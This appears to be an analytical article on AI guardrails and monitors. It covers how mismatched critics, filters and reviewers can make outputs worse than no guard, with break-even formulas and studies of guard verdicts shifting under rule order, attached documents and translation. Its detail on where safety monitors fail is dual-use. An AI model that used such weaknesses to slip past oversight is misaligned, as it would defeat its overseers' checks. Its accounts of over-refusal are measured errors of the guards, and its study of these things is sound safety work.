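# When mismatched guardrails make outputs worse than having no guardrail

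## What guardrails do, and what it means for one to fit badly

A guardrail, or guard, is a component outside an AI model that checks the model's inputs, outputs or planned actions and can act on what it finds. Companies rarely offer a language model to the public without one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists the usual forms: a list of banned phrases, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, a second model that judges the output, and, for models that run code or use software tools, a monitor that inspects each action and can stop it.

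Developers could try to get the same protection by training the model itself. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark for guard models, why many add a separate guard anyway. Safety training can be so shallow that attackers get round it. Retraining a large model whenever a policy changes also takes a lot of data, computing power and time, while updating a small guard takes fewer resources.

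A separate guard also makes mistakes. It can let a bad output through, or it can raise a false alarm by objecting to an acceptable output or action. When a guard's rules don't suit the task or the model, the system can lose so many good answers to false alarms that it does worse than the unguarded baseline, which is the same model on the same tasks without the guard.

### Critics, verifiers and rule filters

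A critic, usually a language model, judges a piece of work and returns a warning or comments, such as "this function fails on an empty list". A verifier accepts or rejects a finished answer or step by running code against tests, checking a rule or asking a model. A rule filter applies written or coded rules and blocks, replaces or edits whatever breaks them. These categories overlap, since the same model can be a critic in one product and a verifier in another, depending on what the surrounding software does with its judgement.

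Guards also differ in when they act. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guards against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), distinguishes guards that screen the prompt, work while the model is generating, or inspect the finished output. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) describes guards that act even later, checking each low-level movement just before a robot makes it. These guards have the most information about the situation, but they must run fast enough to keep up with the robot.

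### From draft to final output

Suppose a customer asks a rail company's chatbot about a cancelled train, and the model drafts a correct reply: "You will get £42 back within five working days." Before the customer sees it, a rule filter flags the draft because it contains a sum of money next to a deadline, a pattern that the company's lawyers have listed as a risky promise. The step the software takes next, called the intervention, determines what the customer reads.

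| Intervention | What happens after the objection | When a good output is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The guard withholds the reply and shows a stock message | Every time |
| Fallback answer | Another model, often a weaker one, answers instead | When the substitute is worse |
| Rewrite | The guard edits the reply, for instance by removing the sum | When the edit takes out something the customer needed |
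| Warning | The model receives a note and carries on | When the model abandons sound work because of the note |
| Rollback | The software undoes an agent's last action and the agent tries again | When the new attempt goes worse |
| Demand to revise | The model or a reviewer writes a new version | When the new version is worse than the draft |

A block, a fallback or a rewrite removes a good output directly. A rollback undoes a good action but lets the agent try it again. A warning removes nothing, so any damage comes from how the model reacts to it, and the same is largely true of a demand to revise.

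Real products mix these. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes three options: a block with a stock message, a mask that replaces personal details with tags such as {NAME}, and a detect mode that only records what the guard found. Detect mode cannot harm an output, so it is a sensible way to try out a guard. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, the guard checks each proposed tool call and either passes it, blocks it or sends back a correction, such as a note that a required parameter is missing. The agent then revises its plan and tries again, up to a set limit. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tests a critic with two interventions, a rollback and a warning appended after the action.

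What a guardrail does after it objects to a request can matter more than the objection itself. Claude Fable is the publicly available version of Anthropic's most capable model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and the restricted Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing firm Vals AI gave an earlier version, Fable 5, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond. Its score varied solely because of how refusals were handled, from 93.18% when an older model answered the questions that Fable's guard refused to 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure.

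### Five kinds of mismatch

A mismatch is a poor fit between a guard's rules or abilities and the task, model, policy or context. Even a well-fitted guard makes errors. Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model able to produce any string of text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. A ban on listed phrases meets that condition, but an idealised ban on false statements does not. The proof doesn't show how often errors occur in practice, so one guard may still fit much better than another.

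The most familiar mismatch comes from borrowing rules written for another task or domain. For example, a history tutor for schools that uses a social network's filter might block a paragraph on the death toll at the Somme as graphic violence. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guard models in eight domains and found that performance varied widely. Meta's LlamaGuard 4 had an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 100 that drops both for missed violations and for false alarms) of 62 to 66 on social media material, but only 5 or 6 on material based on the EU's AI Act and data protection law. Most of that drop came from missed violations, which leave users unprotected but do not spoil good answers, so a low score like this one does not show that the guarded system is worse than the model alone.

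Rules can also target errors that the model does not make. For example, a checker might tell a model to "remember to convert miles to kilometres" after every calculation. If the model already converts correctly, the reminder could occasionally lead it to convert twice. An Anthropic engineering post on long-running coding agents argues that each part of the software around a model rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone. In the post, an evaluator caught real problems in work by Claude Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, the same kind of check was "unnecessary overhead" on tasks that the newer model handled reliably, though it still helped on the hardest parts. Such overhead wastes time and money, which is a less serious problem than making the output worse.

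A reviewer is more dangerous when it is weaker than the writer, at least if the reviewer has the last word. A small model checking a larger model's legal summary might replace a rare but correct term it doesn't recognise with a common, wrong one. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on 116 programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 alone solved 91.4% of them and GPT-5.5 alone solved 71.6%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs and wrote the final version, without being able to run any code, the pass rate fell to 82.8%. GPT-5.5 was allowed to return correct programs unchanged, but it broke 13 working programs and fixed 3 failing ones.

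Sometimes the rules are fine, but the guard receives context that its builders did not plan for. A filter designed for short questions might receive a nurse's question along with three pages from a drug handbook, and flag a dose on page two. Many systems attach retrieved documents in this way. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) found that adding documents changed guards' verdicts on user prompts in 10.9% of cases on average, and on model outputs in 8.4%. Most of the changes were for the worse, often because the guard missed harmful content that it had caught before. Added context can also cause false alarms. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells users that the checks cover files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

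Finally, a critic can go stale as the model changes. Suppose a coding model used to leave functions half-written, and its critic learned to flag the missing part. If the next version finishes its functions but the critic still flags them as incomplete, the model pads out working code. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) points out that advice that once helped becomes redundant, and advice that was once too hard to follow becomes usable. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, collected an agent's failures early, midway and late in training and found that the main causes changed from phase to phase.

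### What "worse than no guardrail" requires

Showing that a guard made things worse requires running the same tasks with and without it. The guard's accuracy on its own test is a poor substitute. Given one run that would fail and one that would succeed, the critic that Vasudev and colleagues built rated the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet it cut one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected another's. Only paired runs show how many failures the guard rescued (the recovery rate) and how many successes it spoiled (the disruption rate).

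The claim also needs a stated measure, which can be task success, safety or some combination. In an invented case, a model receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. Without a guard, it answers 900 of the 990 ordinary requests well and complies with all 10 dangerous ones. With the guard, it answers 860 ordinary requests well and complies with 1 dangerous one. The guard makes task success worse by 40 answers and safety better by 9. A combined score that gives one point for each good answer and one for each dangerous request declined is 900 without the guard and 869 with it, but that score treats a dangerous answer as no worse than an unhelpful one. If preventing one dangerous answer is worth more than about four and a half good ordinary answers (40 divided by 9), the guard is worth having.

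*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a guard that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. The company expected many false alarms and accepted them because help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic. The guard probably led to fewer good answers to biology questions than having no guard would have, but it served Anthropic's main purpose of preventing such help.

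A guardrail with a serious purpose can still block more than it needs to. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the guard with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, while the guard still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally strong. If protection did hold steady, much of the earlier blocking came from poor fit and was unnecessary for safety. Overblocking can even reduce safety. Amer and colleagues note that a withheld answer may have revealed a danger, as when a filter on drug names suppresses a warning against taking two medicines together.

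### Why the full claim needs three arms

Saying that a mismatched guard is worse than no guard means claiming both that the guarded system performs worse than the model alone and that the mismatch is the cause. Testing both claims requires running the same tasks with a fitted guard, a mismatched guard and no guard.

Li and colleagues come close to this design, although their critic advised agents during training rather than guarding a finished product. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, in four simulated settings: an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and a search task. One arm used reinforcement learning alone, a second added a critic that learned alongside the agent, and a third added a frozen critic. Scores are out of 100.

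| Model and setting | No critic | Frozen critic | Learning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, shop | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| Qwen3-4B, household | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, laboratory | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, search | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shop | 83.55 | 84.99 | 89.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, household | 89.50 | 92.50 | 93.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, laboratory | 81.24 | 72.19 | 85.63 |
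| Qwen2.5-7B, search | 42.25 | 42.50 | 46.75 |

The frozen critic did worse than the learning critic in all eight rows, but worse than no critic in only three. Two of those three were in the laboratory, where it fell short by around ten points. In the other five rows, it did better than no critic, though sometimes only slightly. Readers need the first column, which gives the scores with no critic, to see that a frozen critic isn't always harmful.

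In the code review experiment's third arm, Claude reviewed its own programs, and the pass rate stayed at 91.4%, the same as with no review. So a second pass over the code did no net damage in itself, and the loss under GPT-5.5 had to do with which model reviewed the code. Comparing only the two reviewers would have hidden that Claude, the stronger one, didn't raise the pass rate.

Many studies lack one of the comparison arms, either no guard or a better-suited guard. Kang and colleagues score guards against labelled examples, and *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* compares each guard's verdicts with and without added documents. Both can reveal a mismatch, but neither measures how the model would have performed without a guard. The two Fable 5 scores on GPQA Diamond also lack this baseline, because both describe the guarded system and outside testers had no access to Mythos 5. Other experiments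 find that one guard gives worse results than no guard, but they don't test whether a better-suited guard would have done the same damage simply by interrupting. Placebo guards, which interrupt without giving advice, and shuffled guards, which interrupt with scrambled advice, can help answer that question.

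## When intervening loses to doing nothing

Vasudev and colleagues sort the results of paired runs into four groups to compare the failures a guard fixes with the successes it spoils.

| | Fails with the guard | Succeeds with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without the guard | A: still failing | C: recovered |
| Succeeds without the guard | B: disrupted | D: still succeeding |

The unguarded failure rate, p, is the share of all tasks that fail without the guard, (A + C)/(A + B + C + D). The recovery rate, r, is the share of those failures that succeed with the guard, C/(A + C). The disruption rate, d, is the share of unguarded successes that fail with the guard, B/(B + D).

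### The break-even failure rate

Recovered tasks make up p·r of the total, and disrupted tasks make up (1 − p)·d. The guard's effect on the success rate is the difference between them:

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The guard breaks even when the two terms are equal. Solving p·r = (1 − p)·d for p gives the break-even failure rate:

p* = d/(r + d)

The guard helps if the model fails more often than p* and does harm if it fails less often. The change in success is (r + d)(p − p*), so the gain or loss is proportional to how far p is from the break-even rate p*.

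Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a household robotics simulation. Their agent, built on the small model Qwen-3-8B, failed about 89% of the tasks on its own. Intervening recovered about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes, so p* was 0.56/0.68, or about 82%. The failure rate was above p*, and the formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. The best intervention in the pilot gained 4.7 points. This agreement doesn't test the formula, which has to hold when all three rates come from the same runs. The formula makes a prediction only when the rates are applied to new tasks.

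Now suppose that a better agent fails only 40% of the tasks, while r and d stay the same.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Agent fails 89% | Agent fails 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without the guard | 890 | 400 |
| Recovered (12% of failures) | 107 | 48 |
| Successes without the guard | 110 | 600 |
| Disrupted (56% of successes) | 62 | 336 |
| Net change | +45 | −288 |

The better agent would drop from 60% success to about 31%. In both columns, a success is nearly five times as likely to be disrupted as a failure is to be recovered. The guard produces a net gain in the first column only because failures outnumber successes by eight to one. Vasudev and colleagues describe the favourable cases as having d/r below 1. This is true if d and r are the numbers of tasks disrupted and recovered, but not if they are rates.

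A guard can also lose when r, the share of failing outputs it fixes, is larger than d, the share of working outputs it breaks. In the code review experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's 10 failing programs and broke 13 of the 106 working ones, so r was 30% and d was about 12%. At those rates, review breaks even when about 29% of programs fail, but fewer than 9% of Claude's did.

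If a system revises an answer several times, and r and d are the same in every round, the failure rate moves towards p*, wherever it started. With the pilot's rates, an agent that starts by failing 40% of the time would fail 69% after one round, 78% after two and 81% after three. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this limit for models that revise their own answers, showing that accuracy converges to r/(r + d), which is 1 − p*. *MarkovScale* (2026) reaches the same limit by modelling the answer as switching between right and wrong with fixed probabilities. Yang and colleagues found that their predicted curves closely matched five rounds of self-correction across a range of models and datasets, but they only asked each model the question again, without giving it outside feedback.

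### Why an accurate guard can lose

Both r and d depend on how often the guard objects and on what happens after it does. Let s be the detection rate, the share of would-be failures that the guard flags, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of would-be successes that it flags. Let g be the chance that the intervention repairs a flagged failure, and b the chance that it breaks a flagged success. If the guard leaves everything else alone, then:

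r = s·g and d = f·b

Tests of a guard's accuracy measure s and f but not g or b. A block with a stock message, for example, has g = 0 and b = 1. Because its recovery rate is zero, p* is 100%. It can never raise task success, however accurate it is, so the case for using it has to rest on safety.

Mismatch can affect any of the four rates. Rules borrowed from another domain may lower s or raise f, while a reviewer weaker than the writer is likely to lower g and raise b.

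Even a well-fitted guard can do worse than no guard if most outputs are already good. Suppose a hypothetical guard flags 95% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones, and every flagged output is revised. If revision repairs 30% of the flagged bad outputs and breaks 50% of the flagged good ones, the guard repairs 28.5% of all bad outputs (r) and breaks 2.5% of all good ones (d). The break-even failure rate is then about 8%, and below it the guard breaks more outputs than it repairs.

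| Model's failure rate | Bad outputs flagged | Repaired | Good outputs flagged | Broken | Net change per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 38 | 11 | 48 | 24 | −13 |
| 10% | 95 | 29 | 45 | 23 | +6 |
| 40% | 380 | 114 | 30 | 15 | +99 |

The guard is equally accurate in all three rows. But when the model fails only 4% of the time, there are 24 good outputs for every bad one, and most of the guard's flags are false alarms. A developer who upgrades the model and keeps the guard can cross the break-even point without noticing.

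*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) gives the condition under which retrying every flagged answer is better than doing nothing. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, must be above b/(g + b), where g is the share of flagged wrong answers that retrying repairs and b is the share of flagged right answers that it damages. Hegde tried this on 1,319 school maths questions with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model that got 72% of them wrong. The detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 right. Retrying repaired 58 of the wrong answers (g = 12.3%) and damaged 50 of the right ones (b = 74.6%), so precision had to be above 85.9%. It was 87.6%, and the net gain was 8 questions, too few to distinguish from chance.

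Hegde estimates that a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained only 66 questions, or 5 percentage points, and that doubling the repair rate would have gained as much. The first estimate assumes that the newly caught errors are as easy to repair as the others. The same guard would have been harmful with a stronger model. If the model got only 20% of questions wrong and the four rates stayed the same, retrying would lose a net 97 answers per 1,000.

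### Counting costs as well as successes

So far, a rescued task and a spoiled one have counted equally. An older version of the break-even rule, from medicine, allows for unequal stakes. It says a doctor should treat a patient once the probability of disease passes a threshold, which depends on the benefit of treating the sick and the harm of treating the healthy. Pauker and Kassirer introduced this rule in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, which applies it in rural Burkina Faso. *The threshold model revisited* assigns a separate value to each combination of sick or healthy and treated or untreated.

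The same adjustment works for guards. If rescuing a task matters w times as much as spoiling one, the break-even failure rate becomes d/(w·r + d). With the household pilot's rates and w = 5, the break-even rate falls from 82% to 48%.

A guard may also save time rather than tasks. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, study monitors that watch a robot at work and raise an alarm when an attempt seems to be failing. One possible response is to stop the attempt and start again. A failed attempt would have ended in a restart anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the time that the robot would have wasted. A false alarm throws away an attempt that was about to succeed. Setting the savings equal to the losses gives a break-even false-alarm rate, f*. Stopping beats never intervening only if the monitor's false-alarm rate is below it:

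f* = [p/(1 − p)] × [s·c·(T − t)] / [E + C]

- p/(1 − p) is the number of failures for each success when nobody intervenes. The rarer failures are, the fewer false alarms the monitor can afford.
- s is the detection rate, as before.
- c is the cost of one time step, measured in resets, so that one reset costs 1.
- T − t is the time saved by a correct alarm: the average length of a failed attempt minus the average time at which the alarm comes.
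- E is the immediate extra cost of a false alarm. It equals one reset, plus the cost of the time spent before the alarm, minus the cost of the time that the attempt would have taken to succeed.
- C is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor. After a false alarm, the robot has to pay it again.

In one set of simulations, a robot-control model called OpenVLA-OFT failed 13.7% of its attempts. A monitor that tracked how long the robot had gone without progress caught 87.9% of the failures, on average 87 steps before time ran out. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assume that a reset is equivalent to ten typical successful attempts. On that assumption, each caught failure saved about 0.09 resets and each false alarm wasted about 1.24, so one false alarm cancelled the savings from about 14 caught failures. To match doing nothing, the monitor needed a false-alarm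 rate of 1.01%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only about 3%.

These limits depend heavily on the assumed losses. The formula counts a failed attempt as lost time and a reset, and the simulations include no broken equipment or injuries. If stopping a robot early also prevented damage, the monitor could raise more false alarms and still be worth using.

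### When a perfect guard is impossible

A guard that never raises a false alarm has a disruption rate of zero. Amer and colleagues work out when a guard can achieve this and still catch everything it should. They call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted output, and exact if it does both. Either property alone is easy to achieve, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and a guard that passes everything is permissive.

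Their theorem shows that, for a model that can produce any string, an exact guard exists only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. The converse also holds, because that algorithm could serve as the guard. If no such algorithm exists, meaning the policy is undecidable, every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted strings and every permissive guard passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

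| Policy | Does an exact guard exist? |
|---|---|
| Forbid text containing any phrase on a fixed list | Yes |
| Forbid every false statement of arithmetic and no true one | No |
| Forbid every program that would perform a harmful action, and no other | No |
| Forbid every message that would lead an idealised reader to a harmful action, and no other | No |
| Stop a running program just before a harmful action | Yes, if a monitor sees every action and can stop it |

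The impossible case for programs comes from the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. A program might run a long calculation and delete a user's files if the calculation ends. To judge that program from its text, a guard would have to determine whether the calculation ends. A monitor can instead wait and stop the program if it tries to delete the files. The idealised reader in the table amounts to a computer running a program, because it follows any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory, so the result is not a theorem about persuading people.

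Real models also have a maximum output length. For any fixed maximum, the forbidden outputs form a finite list, so an exact guard exists in principle. If the policy is undecidable, however, no general method can construct that guard from the length limit. The theorem also sets no minimum on how often a guard wrongly blocks permitted outputs in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that for any given pattern of use, sound guards can make this error arbitrarily rare.

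Even an exact guard might not raise task success. If the policy forbade exactly the outputs that fail the task, the gain would be p·g, which is zero for a guard that only blocks outputs.

### What r and d leave to measurement

The success formula works for any guard, but r and d depend on the combination of guard, model and task. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, ran about 720,000 agent attempts, changing one part of the system at a time. In one comparison, they added software that returned execution errors to the model and allowed up to three retries. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B on SQuAD, a reading test, this rescued 76.9% of the failures that had left a visible error signal, but only 1.3% of those that had not. Almost all of these rescues corrected the format of the answer. On spreadsheet tasks, the two figures were much closer, at 21.5%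 and 17.4%. On a coding benchmark, the software exposed errors in at least 70% of runs, but the model repaired at most 2% of them because the test results did not show how to fix the code.

The error feedback never lowered a score by five points or more in 96 comparisons across four models. This may be because it responds to errors that have already occurred, while a critic that predicts failure can interrupt work that is going well.

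Changing the model can reverse an intervention's effect. Jin and colleagues also tested skills (written instructions that developers add to a prompt) rather than guards. A skill optimised for Qwen3.5-9B cut the score of a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 62.0% to 13.6% on questions that required combining several facts. GPT-5.6 Sol still included a correct answer in 74.1% of its responses, compared with 76.8% without the skill, but it filled the answer field with a worksheet. With the error feedback added, the score was 12.2%.

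Even for one guard, one model and one kind of task, r and d are averages over cases that may call for different responses. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes two moments with the same risk of failure, one where handing over to an expert would save the task and one where the task is already beyond saving. In the paper's household simulations, when the predicted risk was above 70%, intervening was the best choice in 46% of cases and giving up in 48%. Making the risk scores better calibrated, so that a stated 80% risk means failure 80% of the time, cannot separate these cases if it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

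Zhang and colleagues then trained the same kind of predictor on the value of intervening instead of the risk of failure. In a comparison that used an idealised expert, this cut regret, the average shortfall from the best available choice, from 0.513 to 0.094. In a later test on 300 new tasks, where GPT-5.4 took over when called, a controller trained on the results of interventions succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 37% for one that responded to failure risk.

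Chance also affects r and d. A model may fail a task on one run and complete it on the next, so a guard that does nothing will still seem to recover some tasks and disrupt others. If a model has a 60% chance of completing any task, comparing two unguarded runs would give an r of about 60% and a d of about 40%, which look like the effects of a powerful guard. The break-even rate would be 40%, the same as the failure rate, so the formula would correctly give no net change. But these values of r and d come from the model's own success rate and would change with a better model. The 40% example above therefore calls for caution, because it holds r and d fixed while the agent improves.

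Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deploying a guard, and a safety margin above p*. The margin matters because small pilots give rough estimates. At an 89% failure rate, 50 tasks include only five or six successes from which to estimate d. The predicted gain of 4.5 points is about two tasks out of 50, so two fewer recoveries would have eliminated it. A pilot of that size detects a loss of 29 points much more reliably than a gain of 4 or 5.

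## Tests of guard models on their own

Researchers can measure a guard's detection rate and false-alarm rate without letting it block or change any outputs. They run the guard on examples with known answers and count its mistakes. These tests take few resources, and researchers can repeat them with one thing changed, such as the order of the rules or the language of the request. The guard fits that setting badly if an irrelevant change alters its verdict or a relevant change doesn't.

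### The order and wording of the rules

Many newer guards receive their policy as text with each request, so a company can edit the rules without retraining. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested whether verdicts depend on the order of the rules by rearranging the policy lists in the GuardSet-X benchmark and comparing each model's verdicts across the orderings. The rules and the content stayed the same, so the correct verdict should not change.

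| Model | Verdict unchanged | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79.6% | 75.60% | 72.83% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 89.1% | 77.25% | 77.68% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 65.7% | 60.70% | 67.07% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 86.7% | 81.65% | 74.23% |

Guards that change their verdicts more often are not necessarily less accurate. GuardReasoner-3B changed its verdicts most often, yet its accuracy rose by 6.4 points. DynaGuard-8B was fairly consistent but lost 7.4 points, enough to fall behind the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. Li, Zhao and Xiao also cite standard deviations of 31 to 47 points as a sign that verdicts flip arbitrarily, but these add no information because any yes-or-no score with the same averages has that spread.

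Shuffling the rules can't expose a guard that ignores the policy altogether, because such a guard gives the same verdict in any order. Li, Zhao and Xiao therefore ran a second test, a counterfactual probe. They took content that broke one or more rules and deleted only those rules, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases and its reasoning version in 82%, but DynaGuard-8B, a guard built for user-written policies, did so in only 36%. A guard that still flags the content is raising a false alarm, so a company that drops a rule to stop unwanted blocks may find that many of them continue.

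Li, Zhao and Xiao trained their own guard, LPG, on freshly sampled and shuffled policy lists to discourage such shortcuts. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested LPG by replacing the violated rule with one that permitted the same conduct. LPG cited the right place in the list 91% to 95% of the time but changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

Sadhu and colleagues also built a test that a guard cannot pass by reacting to the rule alone or the case alone. Each set combines two rules with two cases, giving four combinations. For example, one rule might require a firm to delete data within 90 days and the other to keep it for at least 90 days, while one case involves data kept for 30 days and the other for 400. Each rule and each case then appears once with a violation and once without. Guessing gets all four combinations right 6.25% of the time,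 and LPG got them right 1% of the time. A general model that had to answer in a single token got none of the sets right. When it could reason step by step, it got about 74% right in a sample of 40 sets, so the task is solvable, but the verdict takes longer.

Rewording a policy can also change verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote a safety policy in ways that human annotators certified as equivalent, and asked four small models to judge records of agents' behaviour under each version. They also reran identical prompts to measure how often verdicts changed without a rewrite, and subtracted that rate from their results. After the subtraction, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 2.7% to 9.1% of verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini would have looked the least stable of the four without the subtraction, because it changed 7% to 9% of its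 verdicts after a rewrite, but it also changed 6.8% when the prompt was identical.

Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". Weng and colleagues' figures show a much larger response to this real change than to cosmetic ones, although they conclude that the judges respond about equally strongly to both. These models react to how strict a policy sounds, but comparing one rule with the facts of a case, as in the crossed test, may be harder.

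The layout of the question can determine whether a guard flags too much or too little. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators, Llama-3.1-8B chose between two lettered options, "flag" and "do not flag". On XSTest, a set built around harmless prompts that sound dangerous, it flagged 97% of the acceptable prompts. Swapping the letters cut that to 33%. On another benchmark, Gemma-2-9B mostly over-flagged before the same swap and missed 46% of violations after it.

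### Attached documents

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* tested five input guards on 6,795 harmful queries, first with each query alone and then with five Wikipedia passages attached. The verdict flipped in 10.9% of cases, with rates from 3% to 24% depending on the guard. On average, 72% of the flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Random variation between two runs should produce about as many flips in each direction, so this imbalance suggests that the passages had a real effect. A single passage was enough to cause many of the flips, and adding more made only a modest difference. Randomly chosen passages caused flips too.

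On 1,569 harmless queries, the documents flipped about 14% of input verdicts, but only a third of those flips were for the worse. Harmless text seems to push guards towards "safe", which makes them miss dangerous requests but also raise fewer false alarms. A guard mismatched to its context in this way may spoil fewer good answers while protecting users less.

Telling the guards to ignore the documents lowered the flip rate for three of the five input guards, but it raised the proportion of flips that were for the worse in four of the five.

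### Language and the placebo subtraction

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, studied guards that check each action before an agent takes it. They used 1,220 labelled steps from agent attempts and translated only the user's instruction into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The agent's actions, the tool results and the correct verdicts stayed the same.

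A raw flip rate would exaggerate the effect of translation, because some guards change their verdicts after almost any edit. The placebo was an edit with no meaning, which added a space at the end of the instruction and collapsed double spaces. Demirkiran and Ernstberger then calculated:

placebo-adjusted flip rate = flip rate after translation − flip rate after the placebo

TS-Guard changed 9.3% of its verdicts after translation into Turkish and 4.5% after the placebo, so translation accounts for 4.8 percentage points. GLM 5.2 changed 6.5% after translation into Turkish and 6.1% after the placebo, a difference of only 0.4 points. Across the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, this difference averaged 1.5 points for French and 4.4 for Amharic. English paraphrases had less effect than translation on every guard whose verdicts changed at all.

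The adjusted rate doesn't show whether a guard became stricter or more lenient, so the study also tracked false alarms and recall, the share of unsafe steps that the guard caught. The table shows the changes for some of the guards, in percentage points.

| Guard (billions of parameters) | Harmless steps blocked, English | Change in Amharic | Unsafe steps caught, English | Change in Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
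| Nemotron 3.5 (30) | 33.8% | +5.0 | 97.7% | +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 (12) | 30.3% | +2.8 | 100% | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano (9) | 17.2% | −1.4 | 54.0% | −7.4 |
| TS-Guard (7.6) | 7.1% | +1.8 | 89.2% | +0.3 |
| ShieldAgent (7) | 43.8% | −3.8 | 91.8% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (size not given) | 1.2% | 0.0 | 97.7% | 0.0 |

Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps, while every statistically significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that the mid-sized guards still detect attacks but treat a foreign request as suspicious, while the small ones understand the request less well and lose the signal that marks an action as unsafe. Consistent with their explanation for the mid-sized guards, several over-blocking guards changed more verdicts on steps where nothing else in the record repeated the request.

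How well the guards performed in English to begin with may also matter. The mid-sized guards caught 98% to 100% of unsafe steps in English and blocked about a third of harmless ones. They leaned towards blocking, so probably few of the attacks they caught were borderline cases that they could easily start to miss. Nemotron Nano caught barely half of the unsafe steps in English.

Size is only a rough guide. TS-Guard is small and over-blocked, and ShieldAgent raised fewer false alarms in every translated language than in English. Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts didn't change with translation, but they also didn't change when the researchers removed the user's request. On this benchmark, the record of the agent's actions contained enough information for its verdicts. A guard that relies only on that record is unaffected by translation, but it cannot use the request to tell whether the user wanted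 an unusual action.

The changes are also uneven across requests, which the averages don't show. One request for a hotel recommendation in Paris accounted for 26 of the steps, and TS-Guard blocked 12% of them in English and 92% in Turkish. The benchmark has only 58 distinct instructions, so a few of them can move an average considerably, and the study's confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

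### Domains and rules that interact

The best guard depends on the domain. In the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, a general model prompted to act as a guard led on social media, with F1 scores of 76 to 79, while IBM's Granite Guardian 3B led in finance (90) and law (80). Newer and larger versions were not always better. LlamaGuard 4 scored 6 on material based on EU data protection law, compared with 64 for LlamaGuard 2, and the 1-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard 3 had a higher average than the 8-billion-parameter version.

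F1 is a poor guide to how many good outputs a guard would block. Half of the benchmark's examples are acceptable, so a guard that flagged everything would score 67, slightly more than LlamaGuard 4 scored on any type of social media material. On material from online communities, Granite Guardian 3B scored higher than LlamaGuard 4 (71 versus 66), but their recall figures imply that it also flagged far more of the acceptable examples, roughly 59% versus 23%.

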